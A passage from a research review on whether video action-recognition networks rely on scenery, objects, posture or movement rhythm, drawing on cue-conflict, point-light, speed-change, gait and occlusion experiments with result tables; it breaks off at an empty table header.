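UniformerV2 beats TSM by 31 points on SCUBA but by only 4 in contrasted accuracy. Li and colleagues blame its static bias on its starting weights, which came from CLIP, a model trained to match single images with captions. Part of the gap has a less damning explanation, because a network that gets better at interpreting posture in a single frame loses contrasted accuracy even if it uses movement as well as before. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a network that ignores movement from one that can often recognise the action without it.

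The type of static cue a network relies on also depends on the dataset. On UCF101, TSM fell from 94.62 per cent on ordinary videos to 25.60 per cent on SCUBA and 4.21 per cent on SCUFO. It depended mostly on the background and could recognise few actions from the actor's appearance alone. It lost 69 points on SCUBA even though the UCF101 masks are rectangular boxes, which leave some of the original scenery around the person. On HMDB51 the three scores were 70.39, 38.03 and 19.23 per cent, close to the pattern on Kinetics. These are averages over many actions, so they do not show whether accuracy fell more or less on HMDB51's walking clips than on the rest.

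### A motionless figure beside the moving one

SCUBA and SCUFO remove cues, whereas a cue-conflict test keeps two cues that point to different labels, so the network's answer shows which one it follows. Li and colleagues cut a person out of one frame of a video of another action and pasted the figure into every frame of a SCUBA video with a striped background, without overlapping the actor. In one example, a golfer swings a club beside a motionless tennis player, and the correct answer is still golf.

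The extra figure reduced TSM's accuracy on the striped Kinetics videos from 34.34 to 20.15 per cent. Swin-T, a small video transformer, fell from 44.75 to 25.25 per cent. On the HMDB51 version of this test, UniformerV2 scored 34.10 per cent and Swin-T scored 36.58 per cent, although UniformerV2 was nine points better on ordinary HMDB51 videos.

When limited to two labels, the moving figure's action and the still figure's, Swin-T chose the moving figure's in 72.83 per cent of Kinetics videos, 81.94 per cent of UCF101 videos and 85.03 per cent of HMDB51 videos. If it relied only on how the figures look, and both were equally easy to recognise, it would choose each about half the time. Movement therefore appears to influence its answers. The test does not show which aspect of the movement matters, and a network might simply give more weight to whatever changes from frame to frame.

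### A person in another action's scene

A striped background suggests no action, so SCUBA does not show how a network responds when the background suggests the wrong one. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, tested this with the HAT Action Swap test set, which places a person performing one action against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. They counted how often a model named the person's action and how often it named the action that belongs to the background.

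The researchers compared three types of model. Slow-Only is an ordinary video classifier. CLIP and SigLIP2 match images with text, and received only the middle frame of each video. InternVL3, a video language model, received several frames and a written question with five possible answers: the person's action, the action associated with the background and three random others. The researchers tested the first three models both with all 400 Kinetics labels and with the same five choices.

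| Model | Possible answers | Person's action (%) | Background's action (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.71 | 26.24 | 62.05 |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.32 | 15.07 | 80.61 |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.06 | 20.01 | 75.93 |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.81 | 55.41 | 8.78 |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.25 | 53.66 | 17.09 |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.46 | 58.91 | 15.63 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 40.29 | 48.84 | 10.87 |
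| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 5 | 45.73 | 48.39 | 5.88 |

Every model named the background's action more often than the person's. Scores also depend heavily on the number of possible answers. Slow-Only's score for the person's action rose from 11.71 to 35.81 per cent when the list shrank from 400 labels to five, though random guessing among five would give 20 per cent. InternVL3's scores are therefore comparable only with the other five-choice results. In that comparison, it relied less on the background than the other models did, and its largest version chose the person's action and the background's action almost equally often.

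CLIP and SigLIP2 received one frame, so they could not have used movement. Their results concern posture and appearance against scenery. Zhou and colleagues separately varied InternVL3's size and the number of frames it received. More frames led to more correct answers and fewer background errors. A larger model also gave more correct answers, but its background errors persisted. The extra frames may have helped by showing movement or by giving more views of the person, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

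The background's influence varied widely between actions. When the background came from videos of weather forecasts, CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89.09 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure was 69.39 per cent for ice skating and zero for clarinet playing. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how distinctive each action's setting is, since people play the clarinet both in concert halls and outdoors, and no single setting indicates a clarinet. People also walk almost everywhere, so a network trained on varied footage of walkers might depend less on the background to recognise walking than to recognise ice skating, but this is an inference.

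Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on Mimetics, a collection of videos of mimed actions without their usual setting. With 400 possible labels, Slow-Only scored 6.31 per cent and CLIP 5.75 per cent. The videos show real movement and are unedited, so a badly cut-out figure cannot explain these low scores. But a mime may move differently from someone holding the real object.

### How far a list of objects goes

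Editing pixels makes it hard to separate an object from the person using it. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by converting videos to text. One model described eight frames from each video, and a second model reduced each description to a list of visible objects, such as "person, stage, wall, curtain". A classifier then predicted the action from the lists alone. The researchers repeated the test with verbs, after deleting all mention of objects.

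They measured two kinds of success. In the first, a language-based model matched the lists to action names without any training on the dataset, which captures common-sense associations, such as a piano with playing the piano. In the second, a simple classifier learned from the dataset's training videos, so it could also pick up accidental associations, such as a bouquet of flowers with applying make-up.

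| Dataset | Objects only, no training on the dataset (%) | Objects only, after training (%) | Verbs only, after training (%) | Test videos that objects alone identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 63.3 | 80.3 | 73.5 | 73% |
| Kinetics-400 | 45.9 | 60.7 | 42.2 | 55% |
| Moments in Time | 21.0 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 24% |
| Something-Something V2 | 5.3 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 7% |

On Kinetics-400, a list of the objects in a video is enough to name the action correctly about six times out of ten. The "objects" include parts of the scenery, such as walls and stages, so this figure covers both scene and object cues. In a check of 761 objects listed for UCF101 frames, people confirmed that 87.6 per cent were visible, and the model had hallucinated about 6 per cent. Verbs scored low, but they came from descriptions of separate frames and so capture only the movement that a still picture suggests. Their low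 score therefore does not show that movement is less informative than objects.

These scores show only that the shortcut is available in the datasets. To find out whether video networks use it, Shvetsova and colleagues removed the test videos that can be identified from objects alone. They counted a video as identifiable only if nine versions of the objects-only classifier agreed, which gave the percentages in the last column. They then tested existing networks on the remaining videos.

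All the networks lost accuracy, most of all on the datasets with strong object cues. On Kinetics-400, one fell from 85.0 to 71.9 per cent and another from 61.4 to 36.9 per cent. On Something-Something V2, the same two lost 2.4 and 3.4 points. Part of the loss came from a change in the mix of actions, since some classes had lost most of their videos. When the researchers kept the original class proportions, the two networks scored 75.5 and 45.2 per cent on Kinetics-400.

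This drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that networks rely on scenes and objects than a drop after swapping the background. Videos with clear, typical objects may also be well lit and well framed, with movement that is easy to follow, so a network that used only movement might lose accuracy without them too. The differences between networks are more informative, because all of them were tested on the same remaining videos. VideoMAE networks, which learn by filling in hidden parts of videos, lost the least accuracy, and the All-in-one family lost the most.

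### Guessing the verb from the object

Something-Something V2 separates objects from actions better than the other datasets, but networks can still use shortcuts on it if they have to name both. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that label a video with a verb and an object. The training videos include every verb and every object, but some test videos combine them in new pairs. For example, a network might be trained on videos of boxes opening and drawers closing, then tested on a video of a drawer opening.

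Two controlled experiments show how the shortcut can arise. The first used ten verbs and ten objects, with all 100 pairs equally common, so that the object did not help predict the verb. A network with random starting weights learned the objects much faster than the verbs. Objects therefore meet Hermann and colleagues' requirement that a potential shortcut be easy to extract.

In the second experiment, the researchers tied each verb strongly to one object in the training videos. They trained a video version of CLIP on these videos and tested it on verb-object pairs that broke the pattern. It recognised the objects well, but its accuracy for verbs fell below chance. This suggests that the object led the network to the wrong verb, because a network that had merely failed to learn the verbs would score at about chance. The trend also appeared with random starting weights, so CLIP's earlier training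 on images was not the only cause.

That experiment used deliberately extreme training data. Ahn and colleagues ran a more realistic test of C2C, an existing method, on 79,000 videos with 161 verbs and 248 objects, covering only 12.8 per cent of the possible verb-object pairs. With CLIP as its base, C2C classified both verb and object correctly in 46.31 per cent of videos with familiar pairs and 30.08 per cent of those with new pairs. With InternVideo2, a network trained on video, the scores were 51.50 and 39.53 per cent.

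When C2C misclassified a new pair, it often chose a pair from the training videos instead. The share of such mistakes rose from 53 to 63 per cent during training. If mistakes were spread evenly over all possible pairs, that share would be at most about 13 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because many of the pairs that never occur make no sense and a good network should avoid them. With the CLIP base, a large part of these mistakes combined the correct object with a wrong verb, as expected if the network relied on the shortcut.

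On new verb-object pairs, C2C's accuracy fell from 63.60 to 54.36 per cent for verbs and even more for objects, from 67.72 to 56.10 per cent. Using objects to guess verbs would not obviously explain the drop for objects. C2C may also have used verbs to guess objects, or the new pairs may simply have been harder to recognise.

Ahn and colleagues reversed the order of the frame features and compared C2C's internal representation of the verb before and after. The similarity was 0.92, where 1 means identical direction, even though reversing a video of an opening drawer makes it show a closing one. C2C also often confused folding with unfolding. Insensitivity to order would matter less for walking, because a reversed video still shows someone walking, only backwards.

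### When scenery is good evidence

A classifier can be right to use scenery. Suppose it has to distinguish ice skating from roller skating, with equal numbers of clips of each. The movement alone indicates the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and the surface alone, ice or asphalt, 95 per cent. If the two cues err independently, the surface is the better guide whenever they disagree, because, taken alone, its odds of being right are 19 to 1 and the movement's are 4 to 1. The best possible rule for these two cues is to follow the surface every time, which is right in 95 per cent of ordinary clips.

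If a researcher then gives every skater a random surface, the same surface-based rule is right only half the time. If every skater gets the surface of the other sport, the rule is always wrong, while a classifier that uses only movement still scores 80 per cent. A high rate of background errors on swapped videos therefore shows that a network follows the background, but not that it relies on the background too much for ordinary videos.

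Zhou and colleagues measured how removing the scenery from real videos affects accuracy. They gave Slow-Only just the cut-out person and tested it on Kinetics-50, a selection of 50 classes. On videos with swapped backgrounds, the share of correct answers rose from 9.62 to 23.34 per cent, and background errors fell from 23.42 to 2.09 per cent. On ordinary videos, accuracy fell by more than half, from 49.93 to 23.46 per cent. The network now scored almost the same on both sets, as one would expect if it could no longer use the background. The missing scenery may not account for the whole loss on ordinary videos, because cutting out the person can also remove objects that matter to the action, such as a pineapple that somebody is slicing.

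Shvetsova and colleagues likewise say that a strong association between objects and labels is not necessarily bad. They think the best representation of a video would probably include static information, such as objects, as well as actions and their order. How much a classifier should rely on static information depends on where it will be used. A piano is a good clue to piano playing almost anywhere, but flowers in the background are a clue to make-up only in videos like those in the dataset.

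Context may be more useful when part of the body is hidden. If a low wall covers a person's legs, the pavement and a dog's lead in one hand may be among the best remaining evidence that the person is walking. Training methods that make a network ignore the surroundings, such as Li and colleagues' proposal to mix still frames into training videos, could prevent it from using some of this evidence. The tests described here don't measure this effect, because they change the scenery or stop the movement but leave the actor's body as visible as before.

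## When classifiers use motion, is it rhythm, local movement or the whole body?

Some networks use movement. In the test with a moving figure beside a motionless one, Swin-T favoured the moving figure's action. A network that uses a walker's movement might respond to the rhythm of the legs, to a local movement such as the path of one foot, or to the changing posture of the whole body. Psychologists have tried to separate these cues in human vision since the 1970s, and researchers now give some of the same tests to networks.

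### Recognising a walker from a dozen dots

Johansson showed in 1973 that people can, without practice, recognise an action from a point-light display, a video that shows a moving body only as dots at its joints. *Exploring biological motion perception in two-stream convolutional neural networks* (Peng, Lee and colleagues, 2021) traces the debate that followed. Mather, Radford and West (1992) represent an early view that people recognise the action by combining the dots' movements over space and time. But patients with damage to V5/MT, a brain area that processes motion, could still recognise point-light actions, which suggested that posture matters too.

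Beintema and Lappe (2002) showed people a walker made of dots that didn't follow the joints. Each dot appeared at a random point on a limb and moved to another random point on the limb in the next frame, but together the dots still indicated the posture. People could tell whether the walker was heading left or right, and they did better with more dots. Keeping each dot at the same point on its limb for up to eight frames restored some of the local movement but didn't help. With few dots, it made people slightly worse at the task, perhaps because they saw fewer positions from which to work out the posture.

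Casile and Giese (2005) pointed out that the jumping dots still move horizontally a good deal, presumably because they have to stay on limbs that swing forwards and back. People may have used that motion to judge the direction.

Other experiments suggest that people rely on the feet. Troje and Westhoff (2006) scattered the dots of a walker over the screen, which destroyed the body's shape but left each dot's path intact. People could still judge the walking direction, and were better at it when the paths were upright than when they were upside down. Troje and Westhoff suggested that human vision contains a "life detector" tuned to the way an animal's joints move as it travels. Later studies found that people are especially sensitive to the movement of the feet. However, Lu (2010) found that people failed to judge the direction when the display kept the local movement but not the structure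 of the body.

In *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, Han, Wang and Zhang (2024) showed videos to 88 people, who chose one of ten actions for each, such as sitting down, throwing or kicking. People chose correctly 92.50 per cent of the time with 26 dots on the body, and 86.17 per cent of the time with only five, on the nose, hands and ankles. The ends of the limbs, together with the head, therefore provide most of what people need to recognise these actions. The experiment doesn't show whether people depend on these points, because Han and colleagues never removed the hands and feet while keeping the other joints. The ten actions did not include walking.

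People can apparently use both changing posture and the paths of the feet. In principle, a single step provides both cues, so neither depends on rhythm.

### A network with a third of a second of movement

Peng and colleagues trained a two-stream network on recordings of seven actors performing 15 activities, including walking, walking a dog and walking with someone else. Its image branch receives single frames, and its motion branch receives the optical flow over ten consecutive frames.

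At 30 frames a second, ten frames last a third of a second, which is less than one step for a walker who takes one stride (two steps) a second. Neither branch can therefore detect that a stride repeats, so the network cannot be using the rhythm of the legs to recognise walking. It could still use posture, or the direction and speed of a leg's swing.

The researchers tested the network on point-light displays of the same activities, first after training on ordinary video and then after extra training on stick figures. Random guessing would be correct 6.7 per cent of the time.

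| Version of the network | Ordinary video (%) | Dots, after training on ordinary video (%) | Dots, after extra training on stick figures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image branch | 85 | 8 | 24 |
| Motion branch | 70 | 18 | 42 |
| Both combined | 87 | 16 | 23 |

The motion branch was the most accurate on the dot videos, but far less accurate than people. Its 42 per cent probably overstates how well it generalises, because the extra training had already included most of the same movements as stick figures. Combining the branches lowered accuracy, and Peng and colleagues infer that the combined network gives too much weight to the image branch. That weighting may suit ordinary video, where the image branch is more accurate than the motion branch.

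To test the effect of viewpoint, the researchers gave the network its extra training on stick figures seen from the front. Accuracy was 72 to 81 per cent on frontal views, 65 to 73 per cent on views turned by 30 degrees and about 30 per cent on side views. Turning the camera changes the posture and the direction of movement in the picture but not its timing, so the network must have relied mainly on cues that depend on the view. However, these figures are averages over all 15 activities, most of which have no steady rhythm to rely on.

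Peng, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping between the Human Visual System and Two-stream DCNNs in Action Representation*, compared the features that the same kind of network produced for nine actions, including walking and running, shown as computer-rendered figures and as dots. The motion branch grouped the actions in much the same way in both displays, while the image branch did not. The motion branch's features also resembled the brain responses of 12 volunteers more closely than the image branch's did. These results fit the motion branch's better transfer, though they concern the network's features rather than its classifications.

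### Scrambling the dots

Peng and colleagues (2021) also repeated several of the human experiments. They retrained the network's final layers to decide whether an intact point-light walker was heading left or right, then altered the dots.

With Beintema and Lappe's jumping dots, the image branch reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with eight dots and performed at chance with one. Across 16 combinations of dot number and duration, the motion branch's scores correlated more closely with people's (0.94) than the image branch's did (0.70). The motion branch receives only motion, so it should have performed poorly if the display had removed all useful motion. Peng and colleagues suggest that it used the horizontal motion that Casile and Giese had described, in which case jumping dots do not cleanly separate posture from movement.

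Troje and Westhoff's displays come closer to testing rhythm, because some of them change the timing of the dots. In Peng and colleagues' version, each dot either starts at a random point in the stride or moves at its own speed, between half and double the original. With the speed change, if the walker takes one stride a second, one ankle dot might repeat its motion 0.7 times a second and the other 1.6 times. The table compares these changes with the other manipulations in this research.

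| Change to a video of walking | Does each part still repeat? | One frequency for the whole body? | Are the limbs coordinated? | Is the body's shape visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in reverse order | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Frames in random order | no | no | within each frame | yes |
| Dots jump along the limbs | the limbs do, the dots do not | yes | yes | yes |
| Dots start at different points in the stride | yes | yes | no | partly |
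| Dots move at different speeds | yes | no | no | partly |
| Dots scattered over the screen | yes | yes | in time, not in space | no |

Starting each dot at a different point in its cycle leaves its frequency unchanged but can weaken the rhythm between the legs. If one ankle is at A sin(2πt) and the other at A sin(2πt + φ), the distance between them swings with an amplitude of 2A|sin(φ/2)|. In normal walking, φ is half a cycle and the amplitude is 2A. If φ is a quarter of a cycle, the amplitude is 1.41A, and if the ankles move together, it is zero. A detector that follows one ankle would give the same result, while one that measures the distance between the ankles could detect no rhythm.

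People still see walking in displays with either change in timing, though the walk looks wobbly or badly coordinated. They evidently do not need the whole body to move at a single frequency. But each dot still repeats its motion, so these displays do not show how people would respond to a walker with no rhythm.

All versions of the network identified the direction of intact upright walkers without error, although most of these walkers had been training examples. When the researchers changed the dots' starting points or speeds, the network did better with upright walkers than with upside-down ones, as people do. When they scattered the dots, its accuracy fell to chance for both orientations, even though every dot kept its path and rhythm.

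Peng and colleagues conclude that the network has nothing like a life detector. They add that their optical flow method smooths the image and may have blurred the fast movement of the feet. The retraining could also have contributed to the result, because the final layers had learned to judge direction only from intact bodies.

These results don't show whether a network uses rhythm to name walking, because the task was to judge direction. Mirroring a walker changes the ankle's position from x(t) to −x(t), which reverses the sign of a(f) and b(f) in the Fourier transform but leaves the power, a(f)² + b(f)², the same. A classifier that used only frequency would therefore have to guess the direction, even with an intact walker. The network scored perfectly, so it must have used something else to judge direction, but it could still use rhythm to name the action.

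### Walking on the spot

In their last simulation, Peng and colleagues separated limb movement from the body's movement across the screen. They trained the network to judge which way a stick figure faced as it walked forwards, then tested it on three altered versions of the same recordings. The backward-walking version was the original video in reverse. The moonwalk version kept the limb movements of forward walking but slid the body the other way. The in-place version kept the limb movements but held the body in one spot, as on a treadmill.

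| Version of the network | Forward (%) | Backward (%) | Moonwalk (%) | In place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image branch | 91 | 95 | 91 | 60 |
| Motion branch | 97 | 89 | 80 | 63 |
| Both combined | 95 | 91 | 84 | 59 |

Accuracy on in-place walkers fell close to chance (50 per cent), although the figures kept their leg rhythm and body postures. Peng and colleagues infer that the motion branch probably used the direction of travel to decide which way the figure faced. The moonwalk result doesn't fit this well, because a network that relied only on the direction of travel would get nearly every moonwalker wrong, and the motion branch got 80 per cent right. Its accuracy depended more on whether the figure travelled than on which way it went. One possible reason is that all the training figures crossed the screen, so a figure walking in place was unfamiliar.

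After further training to distinguish forward walking, backward walking and the moonwalk, the network became somewhat sensitive to whether limb movements matched the figure's direction of travel. It had not learned this from judging which way a figure faced, which doesn't require that sensitivity.

### Reversed and shuffled frames

Han and colleagues tested more recent networks on naming the action. They created 62,656 test videos in 24 conditions from indoor recordings of ten actions. The networks had trained on ordinary videos of the same actions but not on dots. Han and colleagues' own model, Motion Perceiver, divides each frame into patches and estimates how the content of each patch moves through the whole clip. One part compares these movements with six learned patterns, and another adds up the movement in each of four directions regardless of frame order.

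| Test video | People (%) | SlowFast (%) | R(2+1)D (%) | Motion Perceiver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.00 | 98.63 | 99.02 | 96.45 |
| Ordinary, reversed | 61.83 | 62.18 | 76.23 | 62.32 |
| Ordinary, shuffled | 76.00 | 22.68 | 38.76 | 61.34 |
| 26 dots | 92.50 | 77.98 | 33.39 | 72.16 |
| 6 dots | 86.33 | 55.72 | 18.57 | 69.00 |
| 5 dots | 86.17 | 51.23 | 17.17 | 65.52 |
| 6 dots, reversed | 56.67 | 35.04 | 16.26 | 38.69 |
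| 6 dots, shuffled | 47.83 | 24.30 | 18.43 | 32.65 |
| 8 dots that jump in every frame | 80.33 | 20.29 | 10.53 | 49.68 |

Han and colleagues describe existing networks as only slightly better than chance (10 per cent) on their displays. That is true of R(2+1)D with few dots but not of SlowFast, which processes frames at two different rates and beat Motion Perceiver when there were 26 dots. SlowFast lost its lead when the dots became sparse, and with jumping dots it dropped to 20.29 per cent while people stayed at 80.33. It therefore seems to need either a fairly complete outline of the body or dots that move smoothly, whereas people need neither.

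Reversed videos are still scored against their original labels. A video of someone sitting down, played backwards, shows someone standing up, and both actions are on the list of labels. A person who answers "standing up" has interpreted the movement correctly but is marked wrong. R(2+1)D's score of 76.23 per cent, well above the human score, may therefore reflect less attention to the order of the frames rather than better recognition.

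Shuffling the frames lowered SlowFast's score by 76 points and people's by 22. A shuffled video contains the same postures as the original, so a network that classified each frame separately and averaged the results would lose nothing. SlowFast clearly does not work that way on these ten actions, although it classified many still clips from Kinetics correctly. The type of action probably matters, since Han and colleagues chose actions that depend on movement and do not involve telltale objects or places. Part of the drop may also come from the abrupt jumps between shuffled frames, which no training video contained.

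In tests that removed parts of Motion Perceiver, the learned movement patterns mattered most for dot videos. Removing them lowered accuracy on six-dot videos from 69.00 to 42.52 per cent, while removing the sums that ignore order lowered it only to 64.54 per cent. How a movement developed over time was thus more useful to the model than the total amount of movement in each direction.

A network trained only on motion does not necessarily learn this. Han and colleagues also trained six standard networks on optical flow instead of ordinary frames. All scored above 98 per cent on flow from new videos, but on six-dot videos five scored about 10 per cent and the best scored 30.83 per cent. An optical-flow image of a moving person still shows much of the person's outline, so these networks may have relied on shape. The change of format may also have added to the drop.

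Reversing a video of walking doesn't change the frequency of the leg swings, and shuffling its frames destroys their direction and smoothness as well as their rhythm, so neither isolates rhythm. The choice of actions is a bigger obstacle, because only one of the ten, arm circles, is naturally repetitive. The others, including falling down and picking something up, normally happen once.

*Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues, 2021) tested networks on videos with no body in them. A small square or a handwritten digit traces a circle, line, arc, spiral or rectangle, and the network has to name the path. It can't do this from a single frame or a brief local movement, since part of a circle can look just like an arc. Networks learned the task, but 3D convolutional networks transferred it less well to new objects and backgrounds than did recurrent networks, which process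 frames one after another and keep a running memory, and transformers. So how well a network follows a whole movement depends partly on its design, and two networks could use different motion cues to recognise the same walker.

### Changing the speed

A network that has learned a particular rhythm should make more mistakes when people move faster or slower than in its training videos. *Mask Cross-Attention Transformer for Robust Exercise Recognition Under Execution-Speed Domain Shift* (Warchol and Kwolek, 2026) trained networks on 30 videos of people exercising slowly and tested them on 30 videos with roughly twice as much movement. The 17 classes include push-ups, squats, jumping jacks and one for everything between exercises. An ordinary transformer given greyscale frames classified 55.8 per cent of the fast clips correctly. The paper concludes that standard networks overfit to the speed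 of the training videos.

Their results don't show this. They report no accuracy on new slow videos, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from speed. The people in the fast videos also made more mistakes in the exercises, because they had less supervision. A simple network that averages its features over all frames, and so has no direct way to learn tempo, scored 51.1 per cent, nearly as low as the transformer.

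The experiment provides even less evidence about rhythm. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts about half a second, which is long enough for part of a push-up but not for several. A network could learn how fast the arms bend, but rarely how often the movement repeats.

Posture seems to have remained a more reliable cue than the rest of the image when the speed changed. When the transformer received only the person's silhouette in each frame, its accuracy rose to 71.2 per cent. Warchol and Kwolek's own network, which combines silhouettes with greyscale frames, reached 85.5 per cent. However, silhouettes also remove the background, so robustness to speed does not fully explain this gain.

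Sensitivity to speed need not involve the body. In *No More Shortcuts*, Dave, Jenni and Shah (2024) studied self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on tasks that require no human labels. One of their tasks is to find frames that are out of order. Another is to choose which of three possible distances separated neighbouring frames in the original video. Both should encourage a network to learn how bodies and objects move.

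Dave and colleagues compared networks that received whole frames with networks that received only a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2 per cent of the area. On the speed task, the whole-frame network scored 57.9 per cent and the patch network 52.3 per cent, so a small piece of the image contained most of the information needed. On the ordering task, they scored 87.6 and 78.2 out of 100. The researchers then cropped each frame slightly differently, which made it harder to match details between frames. The whole-frame scores hardly changed, but the patch network fell to 33.1 per cent on the speed task, no better than guessing, and to 26.1 on the ordering task.

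Training with these separate crops also improved the features for recognising actions, raising accuracy on HMDB51 from 55.60 to 58.70 per cent. This is good evidence of a local-motion shortcut in the training tasks, but not in the recognition of walking. It may still complicate speed tests, because a drop in accuracy on faster walkers could be a response to larger changes in small patches rather than to a different stride frequency.

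### Identifying walkers by their size

Gait recognition means identifying people by how they walk. Everyone in the videos walks, so the network has to pick up differences between individuals, and the field's name implies that these differences are in the movement. *The Paradox of Motion* (Cătrună, Cosma and Rădoi, 2024) tested whether this is true for skeleton-based models.

A model given only the joint positions from a single frame has no information about movement, but those positions still show how tall somebody is and how long their limbs are. One such model identified the right person 57.49 per cent of the time on CASIA-B, a collection filmed indoors, where guessing among the 50 people in the usual test set would give 2 per cent. On GREW, which comes from surveillance cameras, it was right 28.19 per cent of the time.

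Cătrună and colleagues tested whether ordinary gait models use this information by rescaling the skeletons to remove differences in height. The accuracy of three existing models dropped considerably. Height may not account for the whole loss, because rescaling can also distort the movement, especially when it gives the skeleton the same height in every frame. Accuracy on CASIA-B also fell markedly when they removed information about the person's position in the picture. Position has nothing to do with gait, so this drop suggests a spurious cue in the way the videos were made.

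Dave and colleagues' results on CASIA-B suggest a similar problem with pixels. Their network, which had not been trained for gait recognition, matched 98.60 per cent of people who walked normally and 92.57 per cent of those carrying a bag, but only 28.66 per cent of those who had changed their clothes. Different clothes can alter a gait slightly, but hardly enough to explain that drop.

Identifying a person is a different task from recognising that they are walking, and body size doesn't help with recognising walking. But these results matter for skeleton-based action recognition because they show that removing the background and clothing does not force a model to rely on movement. A single skeleton with one leg forward and the opposite arm raised slightly in front already looks like someone walking, so a model could learn to label it from the pose alone.

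### The missing test of rhythm

No published experiment appears to have changed only the regularity of walking and measured whether a modern video network still classifies it as walking. The general claim that deep networks recognise walking by its rhythm therefore has no direct evidence for or against it.

The rhythm hypothesis cannot apply to networks whose clips are too short to contain a repeated stride, though these may rely on a single leg swing, which is also an incomplete cue. It is more plausible for networks whose frames span several seconds. A direct test would keep the postures and the direction of each swing, and change only the intervals between steps. For example, four steps lasting 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 seconds take the same two seconds as four regular steps but have no steady rhythm. Because some of these steps are unusually fast or slow, the test would also need clips of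 regular walking at those speeds. If a network recognised the regular walkers at every speed but not the irregular one, that would be the first direct evidence that it depends on rhythm. Clips of cyclists would then show whether that dependence is a shortcut.

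## How much accuracy is lost when the actor or some body parts are hidden?

Occlusion tests measure how much accuracy a network loses when part of the evidence is hidden. The loss ranges from a few points to nearly all of it, depending on the network, how the occluder moves and which part of the body it covers. The tests cannot show which cue the network was using, because a wall in front of a walker's legs hides their posture, direction and rhythm together.

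### Two ways to score the loss

Grover, Vineet and Rawat (2023), in *Revealing the unseen*, compare a network's accuracy on ordinary videos, A, with its accuracy on occluded ones, B, both in per cent. They calculate two scores:

absolute robustness = 1 − (A − B)/100

relative robustness = 1 − (A − B)/A

R50, a convolutional network, scored 89.4 per cent on UCF101 and 39.6 per cent on an occluded version of the same videos, a loss of 49.8 points. Its absolute robustness is 1 − 49.8/100, or 0.50. Its relative robustness, the share of its original accuracy that it keeps, is 1 − 49.8/89.4, or 0.44.

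Absolute robustness makes weak networks look more robust than they are, because a network cannot lose more points than it had. One network in the paper fell from 24.2 to 10.3 per cent accuracy, which gives an absolute robustness of 0.86. MViTv2, a video transformer, fell from 96.5 to 83.5 per cent and scores almost the same, 0.87. Their relative robustness differs much more, at 0.43 for the weak network and 0.87 for MViTv2. Neither score corrects for guessing, which hardly matters with 101 possible labels but would matter with five.

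### Objects pasted over ordinary videos

Grover and colleagues made synthetic occlusions by pasting objects over test videos. They cut the 50 objects, including a cat, a motorcycle and a desktop computer, out of photographs. In UCF-101-O, which contains 3,783 videos, the object covers 40 to 60 per cent of the frame on average. It stays in place, moves in a circle or jumps to a random position in every frame. K-400-O contains 40,000 Kinetics-400 clips occluded in the same way. The percentage is a share of the frame, not of the actor, so the object may hide the actor completely in one video and mostly cover the scenery in another.

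The researchers tested seven networks trained on ordinary videos. Four are convolutional: R50, I3D, X3D and R2P1D (called R(2+1)D above). The other three are transformers. The robustness scores in the table are calculated from the accuracies, and a few differ from the published scores by 0.01 or 0.02.

| Network | Type | UCF101 (%) | UCF-101-O (%) | Absolute robustness | Relative robustness | K-400-O (%) | Relative robustness on K-400-O |
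|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | convolutional | 89.4 | 39.6 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 31.2 | 0.44 |
| R2P1D | convolutional | 88.3 | 48.9 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 24.4 | 0.34 |
| I3D | convolutional | 89.1 | 59.4 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 33.6 | 0.45 |
| X3D | convolutional | 91.2 | 62.4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 34.3 | 0.47 |
| VideoMAE | transformer | 96.0 | 79.2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 58.1 | 0.74 |
| MViT | transformer | 93.5 | 81.9 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 54.4 | 0.71 |
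| MViTv2 | transformer | 96.5 | 83.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 56.7 | 0.73 |

On both datasets, all three transformers kept more of their accuracy under occlusion than any convolutional network did. Accuracy on unoccluded videos would not have predicted how well the models handled occlusion. R50 and I3D were 0.3 points apart on the original UCF101 videos but almost 20 points apart when an object covered half the frame.

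The transformers' advantage comes partly from pretraining. All seven networks had trained on Kinetics-400 before they learned the UCF101 labels. When Grover and colleagues skipped pretraining, the networks were less accurate and less robust, and the transformers lost more relative robustness than the convolutional networks.

### How the occluder moves matters more than its size

Grover and colleagues also varied the size of the occluder, testing static and moving occluders separately. Each pair of figures in this table gives accuracy with a static occluder first, then a moving one.

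| Network | No occluder (%) | Up to 20% of the frame (%) | 20–40% (%) | 40–60% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 89.4 | 84.7 / 52.9 | 71.3 / 34.3 | 46.7 / 16.5 |
| I3D | 89.1 | 85.2 / 56.7 | 71.7 / 40.2 | 46.8 / 23.7 |
| VideoMAE | 96.0 | 94.7 / 87.8 | 91.2 / 80.1 | 81.5 / 66.7 |
| MViTv2 | 96.5 | 94.5 / 87.2 | 89.5 / 82.3 | 81.3 / 72.4 |

A small moving object lowered R50's accuracy almost as much as a static one that covered about half the frame. Every moving occluder also lowered the transformers' accuracy more than a static one of the same size.

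These figures do not fully agree with the results on UCF-101-O. I3D scored 59.4 per cent there, on a mixture of static and moving occluders covering 40 to 60 per cent of the frame, but only 46.8 and 23.7 per cent when the two types were tested separately at the same sizes. The score on the mixture should fall between the other two. Something else about the tests must have differed, so comparisons within one test are safer than comparisons between tests.

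Another test separates the kinds of movement:

| Network | Static (%) | Straight line (%) | Circle (%) | Random jumps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
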